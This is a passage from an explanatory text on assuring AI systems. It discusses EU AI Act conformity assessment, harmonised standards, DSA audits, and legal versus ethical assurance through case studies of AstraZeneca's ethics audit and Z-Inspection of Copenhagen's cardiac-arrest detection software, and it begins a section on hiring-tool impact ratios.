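| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test results, and protection against tampering |

To meet them, the provider needs a risk management process that runs for the whole life of the system. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and complaints, with named people responsible for each. The results go into the technical file, which would include the test on 400 films from the previous section, with its date, method and the signature of the person responsible.

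The Act sets no minimum detection rate. Article 9 requires the provider to test against measures and thresholds it has defined beforehand to suit the system's purpose, so the 90 per cent figure still comes from the supplier.

The system is then assessed against the requirements. If it passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and attaches the CE mark also used on toys and kettles. Most systems on the Annex III list are also registered in an EU database. After the sale, the provider must collect data on how the system performs, correct faults and report serious incidents. The hospital, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent staff and keep the logs.

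A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, even if the system continues to learn after the sale. This is a sensible way to handle updates, but its value depends on how precisely the provider described the changes. An assessor who reads only that "the model will be retrained quarterly" learns very little about what the retrained model will do.

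### Who does the checking

The assessor is either the provider itself or a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the provision with a summary, shows that most providers of systems listed in Annex III assess themselves. The table also gives the dates from which the high-risk rules apply.

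| System | Assessor | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Program that scores borrowers | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that reads customers' emotions from their faces | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Face identification for the police | As above, but the market surveillance authority (the regulator for products on sale) replaces the notified body | 2 December 2027 |
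| X-ray program | A notified body, under medical device law | 2 August 2028 |

In self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its own technical file for compliance, and checks its design and development process (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). The provider does not have to show any of this to an outsider before selling the system. Accountants would not call this assurance, because the provider is both the responsible party and the assurer.

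A notified body goes further. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality system and the technical file, then continues to monitor the quality system. It can ask for the training and test data, demand more tests, and run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. This is much closer to what the testing firm does in the hospital example, although the body may still rely mainly on the provider's own tests.

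A program that can deprive someone of a job needs no outside check, while one that reads shoppers' moods may need one, partly because there is a shortage of assessors. The Commission may extend outside checks to the rest of the Annex III list, but in deciding it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Self-assessment also has merits, because the provider knows the system best and is liable if its declaration is false. But the provider also has the most to gain from a pass, so a job applicant would be unwise to treat the provider's declaration as independent evidence.

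### The presumption of conformity

A requirement such as "appropriate accuracy" is hard to check, so the Act relies on harmonised standards to turn its requirements into technical specifications. A provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that thinks the system breaks the law then has to show why the presumption fails. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own methods satisfy the Act.

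*Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, Springlex's copy of the provision, limits the presumption to "the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider that follows a standard covering only data quality is therefore not presumed to meet the requirements on human oversight. The presumption also does not make a system safe. If a standard prescribed a poor way of measuring accuracy, every provider that followed it would still be presumed to comply.

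Private organisations write these standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI in June 2021. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

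The missing standards were one reason for postponing the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation also lists delays in setting up national authorities as a reason. The Parliament's research service dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, but the text records the Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signatures on 8 July. The regulation came into force on 27 July.

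EN 18286, on quality management, was the only harmonised standard to have appeared by October 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and that the Official Journal published its reference on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a broader suite, but the rest was still in development. A provider can therefore follow an official standard for organising its work, but has none for how accurate its system must be, how to test its data or how to arrange human oversight.

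Even the legal effect of that one standard is slightly unclear. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the duties on general-purpose models and to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (those in the first table), but quality management is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment added a paragraph that refers to a presumption for both sections, so the legislators evidently assume that standards can cover both, but they did not change the original sentence.

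Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the substitutes that the Commission may adopt. If neither is available by December 2027, all of these providers will need an outside assessment. Providers of recruitment software will not need one in either case, so the missing standards only leave them with less guidance for assessing themselves.

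Critics disagree about what is wrong with the AI Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly gave people more time to comply. That description of the amendment is largely fair, since the main requirements remain. However, the amendment also tells the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people equally well, so that the AI Act's duties can be reduced. The X-ray supplier may then have a shorter list of duties than the one above.

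Others object to how the standards are written. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about the bodies that write them, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The inquiry followed a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, as the European Commission noted in its reply. The complaint matters for assurance because choosing a threshold can be a political decision, and a technical committee may make it with little public scrutiny. The Commission has separately proposed to speed up standard-setting and involve smaller companies more, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Wider participation may help address the complaint, though it tends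 to slow committees down.

### Systems already on the market

The postponement also lets more systems go without assessment, because high-risk systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, a type and model counts as on the market once its first unit is sold. If the X-ray supplier sells one copy in July 2028, it can keep selling identical copies in 2032 without an assessment under the AI Act, although medical device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

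So a buyer can't infer that a product lawfully on sale in 2029 has been assessed under the Act. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even when a better model is available, because a significant improvement would trigger all the Act's duties.

### Other forms of legal assurance

Conformity assessment takes place mostly before a product is sold. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, instead requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for society, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers, among other things, the algorithms that recommend posts and videos.

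The auditor aims for reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use, and reaches a conclusion on each duty. The overall opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative conclusion makes it negative. In the first reports, published in late 2024, several platforms received negative opinions even though their auditors had found them compliant with most duties. The overall opinion is therefore a poor basis for comparing platforms, because a service that is slow to update its terms and one that has ignored a serious risk to children could both get a negative one. The conclusions on single duties are more informative, but many duties are defined by words such as "reasonable" and "effective", so the auditor often has to decide what counts as compliance.

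A platform that gets anything short of a fully positive report must respond within a month, either adopting the auditor's recommendations or explaining why not. The 2026 amendment connects these audits to the AI Act by making the platform's risk assessment and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into a very large platform. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate for itself. But information obtained under one of the two laws can be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which is surprising in a system meant to connect them.

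Regulators also conduct their own audits and inspections. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines for systems within its remit, and national authorities police most others. Unlike a private auditor's findings, theirs can lead to a binding order. In December 2025, for example, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for transparency failures.

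A legal opinion is the cheapest and most common form of legal assurance. A lawyer applies the law to facts the client supplies and gives a reasoned view on whether a use of the system is lawful. Even a well-reasoned opinion is unreliable if those facts are wrong. If the lawyer assumes that the program treats men and women alike, the opinion provides no assurance on that point.

These forms differ in how far they bind anyone. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

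| Form | Who gives it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Legal opinion | A lawyer, usually for a client | Nobody |
| Digital Services Act audit | An auditor the platform pays | The platform must respond but may reject the advice |
| Declaration of conformity | The provider | The provider, which takes responsibility for compliance |
| Notified body's certificate | An outside assessor | The provider can't sell without it where the law requires one, but authorities and courts may disagree |
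| Regulator's decision | A public authority | The company addressed, unless a court overturns it |
| Final judgment | A court | The parties, and often later courts on the meaning of the law |

A document's legal force does not reliably indicate the quality of its evidence. A declaration of conformity ranks above a platform audit in the table, even though its issuer is assessing its own product. The most careful study of a system may be a technical report attached to a non-binding legal opinion. Even a final judgment usually settles one dispute, relies on the evidence the parties chose to bring, and concerns a version of the system that may no longer exist.

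### What the words require

Every form in the table except the last involves predicting how a court would read the law, and AI law contains many phrases that leave room for argument. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", accuracy must be "appropriate", and any remaining risk must be one the provider judges "acceptable".

One example of how this affects an assessor is the ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maker of a general image generator breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the amendment's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

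Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts and gets three forbidden images. The assessor can calculate the failure rate and compare it with those of other generators, but can't determine from these figures whether the reduction is sufficient. The preamble doesn't resolve the question either, because it explains one open-ended term with another. An honest legal assurer would report the rate, say how it compares with the best available safeguards, and give an opinion on whether a court would probably find the reduction sufficient.

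Legislators have good reason to write like this. A fixed limit would soon be out of date, and it would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. Standards and guidance can narrow the range of plausible readings, and court judgments narrow it further. But the high-risk duties do not apply before December 2027, so no court can have ruled on a breach of them yet, and assessors will at first have to work without precedent.

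### Lawful for one use

Many legal duties depend on how someone uses a system. A general chatbot that drafts letters is not high-risk. If a company adapts it to rank job applicants, that new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to help by handing over technical documents, describing known limitations and giving access for testing. A supplier can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company that does so anyway still takes on the provider's duties, but can't demand the documents it needs to meet them.

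A developer's claim that its model is "AI Act compliant" is incomplete unless it states the model's purpose. The Act does place separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can follow a code of practice to show that they meet them. But following the code gives no presumption of conformity, and the model may still be used in an unlawful hiring tool.

A customer's behaviour can change the legal character of what the supplier does. The German credit agency SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied credit scores and that banks decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An assessor who had examined only the scoring software would not have known how much weight the banks gave to the scores, which was the most important fact.

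### Several laws, several places

An assessment under one law seldom shows compliance with the others. The hospital's X-ray program has to satisfy medical device law, data protection law and discrimination law as well as the AI Act. *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method* (Fabiano, 2026) maps the links between the AI Act and fourteen surrounding legal instruments. Some of these links let compliance with one law count toward compliance with another, within limits. For instance, a high-risk system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but not its requirements for accuracy or human oversight.

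For each link between two laws, Fabiano also checked whether the description of law A's effect on law B agreed with the description of B's relation to A. The check exposed six wrong article references and three inaccurate legal descriptions while the map was still being built. These results come from one author's map and are little guide to error rates elsewhere, but they suggest that a compliance checklist covering several laws should itself be tested.

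Showing compliance takes more work when a hiring tool is used in both New York City and the EU, because neither the city's yearly bias audit nor an EU declaration satisfies the other jurisdiction's rules. Within the EU, the text is the same everywhere, but national authorities do most of the enforcement, and the amendment itself mentions the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application". A useful legal conclusion therefore specifies the country, the law, the date and the use, much as a technical claim specifies the scanners and the version.

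The date matters because law usually lags behind technology. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models later. The Act as published in 2024 had no specific ban on "nudification" apps, although some uses of them could already break criminal or data protection law. If the present timetable holds, the last high-risk rules will apply seven years after the proposal. During such gaps, a legal assurer may correctly report that a system breaks no specific rule, and a reader may wrongly conclude that legislators have considered and approved it.

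Courts rule even later, and they can disagree with each other. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal in London ruled in 2020 that a police force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful, although a lower court had found it lawful the year before. A lawyer who relied on the first judgment would have given reasonable advice that turned out to be wrong.

### Sanctions and public authority

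Defenders of legal assurance reply, with good reason, that a company can ignore a poor technical report or abandon its ethical principles, but it can't lawfully ignore a regulator. Authorities can compel a provider to hand over documents, order it to fix a system, and take the system off the market. A breach of the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The legal baseline also has a public mandate, because elected politicians debated the Act and can amend it.

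The threat of sanctions also improves the evidence. A provider that must keep a technical file for ten years, and knows an authority may inspect it after an accident, has a reason to record failed tests as well as successful ones. This is probably the best argument for internal control, which would otherwise be little more than a company's favourable assessment of itself. The strength of the argument depends on whether authorities have enough staff to inspect the files, and the delays in setting up national authorities are not encouraging. The 2026 amendment also reduced the maximum fine for many medium-sized firms, which now face the lower of the two limits. For a company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million.

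Even with public authority behind it, compliance with the Act does not prove that a system is safe. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A national authority that finds such a system can require the provider to remove the risk, even though the declaration of conformity was correct.

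## Ethical assurance: checking a system against principles beyond the law

Many objections to a lawful system concern choices that the law leaves open. The X-ray program, for example, moves marked films to the front of the radiologists' queue, so everyone else waits a little longer, including patients with urgent conditions that the program does not look for. The AI Act has no rule on how a hospital should order its queue, and a detection rate of 90 per cent does not settle the question either. An ethical assessor would ask whether the hospital considered the patients who wait, and whether it has good reasons for making them wait.

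The usual name for this work is ethics-based auditing. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) define it as a structured process for assessing the past or present behaviour of a person, organisation or technical system for consistency with moral principles or norms. They avoid the phrase "ethical audit" because it could mean an audit carried out ethically.

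### From a principle to a report

Suppose the hospital asks an outside panel to assess how it uses the program. The panel first needs a baseline. It could use the hospital's own published principles, a professional code, or the four principles of the European Commission's expert group: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how and why a system reaches its results.

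The panel then turns each principle into questions about this program in this hospital, and decides what evidence would answer them.

| Principle | Question for the X-ray program | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Can patients really get a reading without software? | Leaflets, a count of requests, interviews with reception staff |
| Prevention of harm | How much longer do patients with other urgent conditions wait? | Reading times before and after the purchase |
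| Fairness | Does the program miss more collapsed lungs in some groups? | Detection rates by sex, age and ethnic group |
| Explicability | Can a doctor tell a patient why another film went first? | Interviews with radiologists and patients |

The panel needs documents, tests and testimony because each can expose faults in the others. Patients may be told in a leaflet that they can have their scans read without software, even though the receptionist has never heard of the option. Radiologists may be sure that nobody waits longer, but the hospital's time stamps may show otherwise.

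The panel also has to consult the people affected, whom the accountants' three-party model can leave out. The program helps patients with a collapsed lung but may leave patients with other conditions worse off. If the panel consults only the hospital's patient council, it will miss patients who lack the time or health to serve on it.

The panel then considers the conflicts. On the earlier figures, the program marks 1,170 films a year, or about three a day out of 55. If a radiologist spends five minutes on each, the other patients wait at most about a quarter of an hour longer. Some people who disliked queue-jumping will drop their objection when they see that figure. Others will point to the rare patient with a torn aorta, for whom a quarter of an hour can be fatal. The panel has to use its own judgment to weigh the risk to that patient against the benefit to people whose collapsed lungs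 are now treated sooner, because no calculation can settle the question.

The report should set out the baseline, the evidence and the people consulted. For each conflict, it should record what the panel recommends, why, and who disagreed.

### With and without the company's help

Everyone cooperates in this example, but in adversarial audits outsiders examine a system without the provider's help and often against its wishes. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found that they were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Academics have also used published documents to assess British police forces' use of facial recognition. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, considers outside audits, such as the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation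 of risk scores in criminal sentencing, "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy" about harm from AI.

Adversarial auditors choose their own baseline and publish what they like. Because they mostly see outputs, they can show that a system treats people badly, but usually can't tell whether the provider knew, what alternatives it considered or why it rejected them. Cooperative auditors can read meeting minutes and question the engineers. In return, the provider usually has a say in the audit's scope and in who reads the report.

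### AstraZeneca's audit of itself

The drug company AstraZeneca employs more than 76,000 people and uses AI to search for new medicines, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published five principles: data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A year later the company hired an outside firm to check how far its staff had adopted them.

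Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. The article discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. A confidentiality agreement keeps the auditor's name secret.

Before the audit, AstraZeneca staff wrote a compliance document that broke each principle into more concrete commitments. Under "fair", for instance, the company would "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". The auditors reviewed the company's overall procedures and then looked more closely at selected AI projects. They interviewed decision-makers and examined sample documents. They asked how a team had collected, cleaned and processed its data, and followed up on the answers. One auditor said the richest information came from those follow-up questions, not from a prepared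 list.

The auditors tested no models and reviewed no code or datasets in detail. Some employees found this odd, and one said of the questions about assumptions and paperwork, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Even without this testing and review, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a working year for one person.

AstraZeneca first had to decide what counted as AI, a problem that, like most of the difficulties, had little to do with moral philosophy. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some statisticians and managers feared new paperwork for methods they had used for decades. The company settled this with examples instead of a definition. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis.

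This was practical, but it made it hard to list all the company's AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to identify and select projects for closer review, which seriously weakened the sample. Even if every project they saw was in good order, they would have had little basis for an opinion on the others.

Systems bought from suppliers also caused problems. When asked about the training data for one of them, an employee answered, "We don't have access to that data", and suggested asking the outside partner. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company with strict rules for its own systems and loose rules for those it buys may move its riskier projects to suppliers. They recommend including ethical criteria in the purchasing process.

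The audit changed managers' behaviour before it produced any findings. Those who knew it was coming talked to their teams about the principles and set up procedures to show that they followed them. These efforts could raise awareness, since parts of the organisation had still not heard of the compliance document a year after the board published the principles. One employee worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal.

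The study is good evidence that a large company can carry out an ethics audit and that the prospect of one gets managers' attention. It does not show whether any AI system became fairer or safer, because the researchers did not try to measure that, and their article does not give the auditor's verdict. They concede that an audit of procedures without technical tests cannot produce verifiable claims about the effects of self-learning systems over time. *Auditing of AI* (2024), an overview of research in the field, describes broad ethical assessments and narrow technical tests of bias as dependent on each other, but AstraZeneca's audit included only a broad assessment.

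### Z-Inspection and the emergency calls

In Z-Inspection, a mixed panel examines a particular use of a system to identify what could be wrong with it. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau et al., 2021) applies the method to software that listens to calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Each minute without resuscitation cuts the chance of survival by about 10 per cent, so a dispatcher who recognises the arrest can save a life by telling the caller how to do chest compressions.

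The emergency service's researchers had already run two studies. In the first, they played recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014 to the software. It recognised cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers (a median of 44 seconds against 54) and caught more of them, but only 21 per cent of its alerts were correct, compared with 33 per cent for dispatchers. The second was a randomised trial of 5,242 calls. The software again caught more arrests than dispatchers did alone, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not. The service began using the software in autumn 2020, before the researchers published the trial.

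The panel had about 30 members, including philosophers, doctors, lawyers, social scientists and engineers. It began by checking for conflicts of interest and agreeing on the boundaries of the assessment. It then worked through scenarios of use, which set out who is involved in a call, what each person wants and what might go wrong. Through these scenarios, the panel found problems that an average accuracy figure hides. The software missed more cardiac arrests when the caller was in another room or on the way to the patient, and when the caller spoke a heavy Danish dialect or no Danish.

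Members first described the issues in their own words and, according to the article, were hard to stop. Four working groups then separately matched each issue to one of the expert group's four principles and its more detailed requirements, and a workshop merged the results into ten issues and nine tensions between values. The panel also made preliminary recommendations, some of which address particular issues fairly directly.

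| Issue | Principle | Related recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers can't tell why the software gives an alert | Explicability | Show what weighed most in the prediction, such as particular words |
| The training calls may under-represent some accents and groups | Fairness | Rebalance the training data, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on the software |
| The trials lacked a diverse group of patients and dispatchers | Fairness | Involve possible future patients and callers |
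| Nobody is sure whether the software is a medical device | Prevention of harm | Ask the authorities whether it needs certification |

The hardest question was whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. A patient in cardiac arrest suffers the same harm whether the software missed the arrest or the dispatcher overruled a correct alert. If the software catches more arrests than dispatchers do, letting them overrule it will probably lead to more deaths. But in the trial, fewer than one in five alerts was correct. If dispatchers had to act on every alert, they would send ambulances to many people who did not need one, possibly leaving fewer for people who did, and they might stop using their own judgement. The panel set out both sides and left the question open.

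This is far more specific than a promise to respect autonomy, and a service that read it would know what it had to decide. The evidence behind it is weaker. When the article appeared, the panel had not yet verified the claims it had collected, which is the last task of the assessment stage. It also did not assess whether the software complied with the law. The article states in one place that dispatchers helped design the alert and in another that they were not involved in designing the system. Both may be true in some sense, but verification should have resolved the point. The panel reproduced the trial's results from anonymised data, but it could not examine the software itself because the details were proprietary and the panel had decided not to contact the vendor directly.

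The panel's classification of the tensions is also questionable. It called eight of the nine "true dilemmas", meaning that any AI system faced with the same problem would have them. One of the eight was accuracy against fairness, which the panel included because biased training data might disadvantage minorities. But the panel also recommended more representative data, which might improve both accuracy and fairness.

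The assessment team was not fully independent of the project. The vendor took no part, but the leader of the emergency service's project was on the team and co-wrote the article, which calls the exercise a self-assessment that independent experts carried out jointly with the project's owner. More recently, *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) applied Z-Inspection to a Korean tool that explains people's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. Five of the paper's 16 authors belong to the graduate school in Seoul whose researchers built the tool. That arrangement suited their purpose, which was to improve the design, but a hospital looking for independent assurance would want other assessors.

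*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) suggests that Z-Inspection could prepare providers for the administrative work of complying with the AI Act, and reports that it has improved systems' alignment with ethical principles and raised stakeholders' trust. The work it cites for these reported benefits is by Zicari and others who developed the method, so an outside evaluation would be useful.

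### What ethics auditors mostly do

AstraZeneca and Copenhagen are unusually well-documented cases. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) gives a view of ordinary practice, based on interviews with 34 people involved in AI ethics auditing in seven countries. It reports that the audits follow the stages of a financial audit but tend to lack robust stakeholder involvement, measures of success and external reporting. Schiff and colleagues found the audits "hyper-focused" on bias, privacy and explainability, to the exclusion of other principles, and linked this to regulators' emphasis on managing technical risks. Auditors also complained of too few staff, poor data and unclear rules.

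At the hospital, such an audit would probably cover the program's detection rates for men and women and the security of the films. It might leave out the queue and the receptionist who has not heard of the opt-out.

Thirty-four interviews can't show how common each failing is, and auditors may describe their work differently than their clients would. Still, the AstraZeneca audit fits much of the description. Its audience was the company's own decision-makers, and its evidence came from managers and documents. The criticism that audits are too narrowly technical doesn't apply to it, because it included no technical tests.

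Work from 2025 and 2026 supports some of these findings and qualifies others. Nandi (2025) concludes in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* that the field still has to standardise its procedures and decide what skills an audit team needs. The assessment by Beuthan and colleagues is a counterexample to the finding that audits are narrow. It combined Z-Inspection with the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and covered medical, legal and ethical questions as well as technical ones. But it was a research project with experts from several universities, and a company on a short deadline is unlikely to pay for anything similar.

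### Can a company fail its own principles?

AstraZeneca's auditor judged it against principles the company had written itself. A company that writes its own principles can leave out any it expects to fail. Floridi calls a related habit "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks principles from the many published lists to justify what it was already doing.

A company's promise is worth checking even if the company chose it, because customers and employees may have relied on it. The auditor can also use an outside list, as Z-Inspection panels do. The accountants' standard, ISAE 3000, goes further by requiring the baseline to be complete and neutral, so an assurer working under it would have to object to hospital principles that never mentioned harm to patients. But many people who sell ethics audits are not accountants, and a client who dislikes the objection can hire one of them instead.

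A more basic complaint is that the principles are too vague for any system to fail them. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, cite findings that 75 per cent of ethical frameworks contain only general principles with very little detail, and that more than 80 per cent offer little or nothing on practical application. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023), writing as users of Z-Inspection in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, also describe the guidelines as high-level and abstract. AstraZeneca's commitment to "endeavour" to use inclusive data shows that a compliance document doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a team could meet that commitment by looking for better data for a week and then giving up.

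Much of this is bad drafting, which the company can correct. The hospital's promise that any patient may have a reading without software is also an ethical commitment, and one refused request would break it. But a precise test can miss problems. If the panel replaces "fair" with a maximum gap of three percentage points between men and women, the hospital can pass while the program does badly on patients with curved spines. Mökander and Floridi note that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target, and that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. They would use numbers to start a discussion about a system, not to decide whether it is "ethical". That is sensible advice for a company that wants to improve, but a buyer who wants to know whether the system meets a standard may not get an answer.

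Zhou and Chen criticize Z-Inspection, among other methods, for asking general questions and neglecting the requirements of particular fields. This criticism does not fit the Copenhagen case well, since the panel there considered details as specific as which room the caller was in. Their criticism about users is stronger, because the callers and patients had no part in designing the Copenhagen system. They propose starting from users' requirements and writing ethical assurance as a structured argument with evidence for each claim.

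### Disagreement without a referee

When two members of an ethics panel disagree about whether dispatchers must obey alerts, no higher authority can settle the question. The Copenhagen panel "forced consensus" by having members write short descriptions and match them to the expert group's principles, which sacrificed some nuance, according to its article. Agreement that an issue belongs under "respect for human autonomy" is also mostly agreement about how to classify it, so members could all put the question of alerts there and still give opposite answers.

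A panel's conclusions may also depend on who sits on it. Thirty academics and clinicians could reach a consensus that thirty dispatchers would reject, and neither group has a special claim to be right.

The objection is strong, but much moral disagreement rests on disagreement about facts, and an assessment can settle some of those factual disputes. In the hospital, the dispute about queue-jumping shrank once people knew that the wait was fifteen minutes, not half a day. In Copenhagen, a trial that tracked patients' survival would considerably narrow the dispute about alerts. The emergency service's researchers estimated that such a trial would take about eight years at a single centre or require several centres.

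The decision also can't wait for philosophers to agree, because dispatchers will take the next call under some rule about alerts, even if it is unspoken. If nobody deliberates, even imperfectly, a software team or a busy manager will usually make the decision without realizing it.

### Ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical talk or assessments whose main purpose is to make a company look good. Some clients are open about wanting this. Emre Kazim of Holistic AI told Tech Monitor, a trade publication, that AI auditing had split into light consultancy, for companies that want general guidance, an ethics strategy or a "reputational boost", and forensic audits of data and algorithms. A company that mentions an "audit" on its website could mean either.

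*Outsider Oversight* objects to laws and proposals that rely on audits "commissioned, executed, paid for and controlled by the companies being targeted". In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) is more hopeful about such audits but shares part of the worry. Without a shared understanding of what an ethics audit is, people will find it hard to verify claims that a system has had one, and such claims may do more harm than good by giving a false sense of security.

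A report can still have value when the company being audited pays for it, since companies pay their financial auditors too. But a listed company's financial auditor works to a public standard and issues an opinion that the company must publish, even when it is unfavourable. Ethics auditors often have no public standard to follow, and the companies they audit often don't have to publish their findings. AstraZeneca could truthfully have announced in 2022 that it had undergone an independent ethics audit. A patient reading this would have learned nothing about how any of its models behaved, and might well have assumed that somebody had tested them.

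Readers can partly protect themselves by checking for the baseline, the list of systems examined, the kind of evidence used and the faults found. A report that lists no faults is especially suspect, because a panel that spends weeks on a real system will nearly always find some. It also helps to know whether the company could have blocked publication. If it could, most published reports will be flattering, even if every auditor is honest.

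### What a good assessment can settle

If the hospital's panel does its work well, its report can establish that the hospital considered the patients who wait longer, that it accepted a delay of up to 15 minutes for them in exchange for faster treatment of collapsed lungs, and that it gave certain reasons for doing so. These are claims about what people did, and an assurer can check them like any others. Minutes that discuss the waiting patients are evidence that the hospital weighed the trade-off if they date from before the purchase, but not if somebody wrote them the week before the panel arrived.

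The report can also show that a reason is bad. If the hospital defends the delay by saying that radiologists read every film within an hour, but the time stamps show that some films wait until the next morning, the defence fails regardless of anyone's moral views.

But the panel can't prove that the trade-off was right. A patient representative may accept every figure in the report and still believe, without being mistaken, that a hospital should never delay one emergency to treat another that a machine happens to recognise. The report can only record this objection and the hospital's answer, so that whoever decides knows about both.

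The reasons also depend on the facts at the time. If the supplier extends the program to ten more conditions and the number of marked films rises from three a day to thirty, the wait could grow from a quarter of an hour to two and a half hours. The hospital would then need to ask the question again, even if the new version is more accurate and complies with the law.

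## Hiring tools: one number with technical, legal and ethical meanings

Employers who screen job applicants with software need all three kinds of assurance, and they often use one figure, the impact ratio, for all of them, though its meaning differs in each. A statistician uses it to compare two selection rates. An American discrimination lawyer treats a low ratio as evidence that the employer may have broken the law, and an ethics panel may see it as a sign that some people aren't getting a fair chance.

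### The four-fifths guideline

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, has long used a four-fifths guideline. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure works against a group, whatever the employer intended. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb".

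Suppose a retailer uses a tool to screen applicants for one kind of job. The tool selects 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants in group A (20 per cent) and 850 of the 5,000 in group B (17 per cent). Group B's impact ratio is 17/20, or 0.85, so the tool passes.

The ratio ignores how many people applied, so an assessor should also check whether chance could explain the gap. The usual check divides the difference between the two rates by the typical size of a chance difference:

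*z* = (*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*ₐ + 1/*n*ᵦ)]

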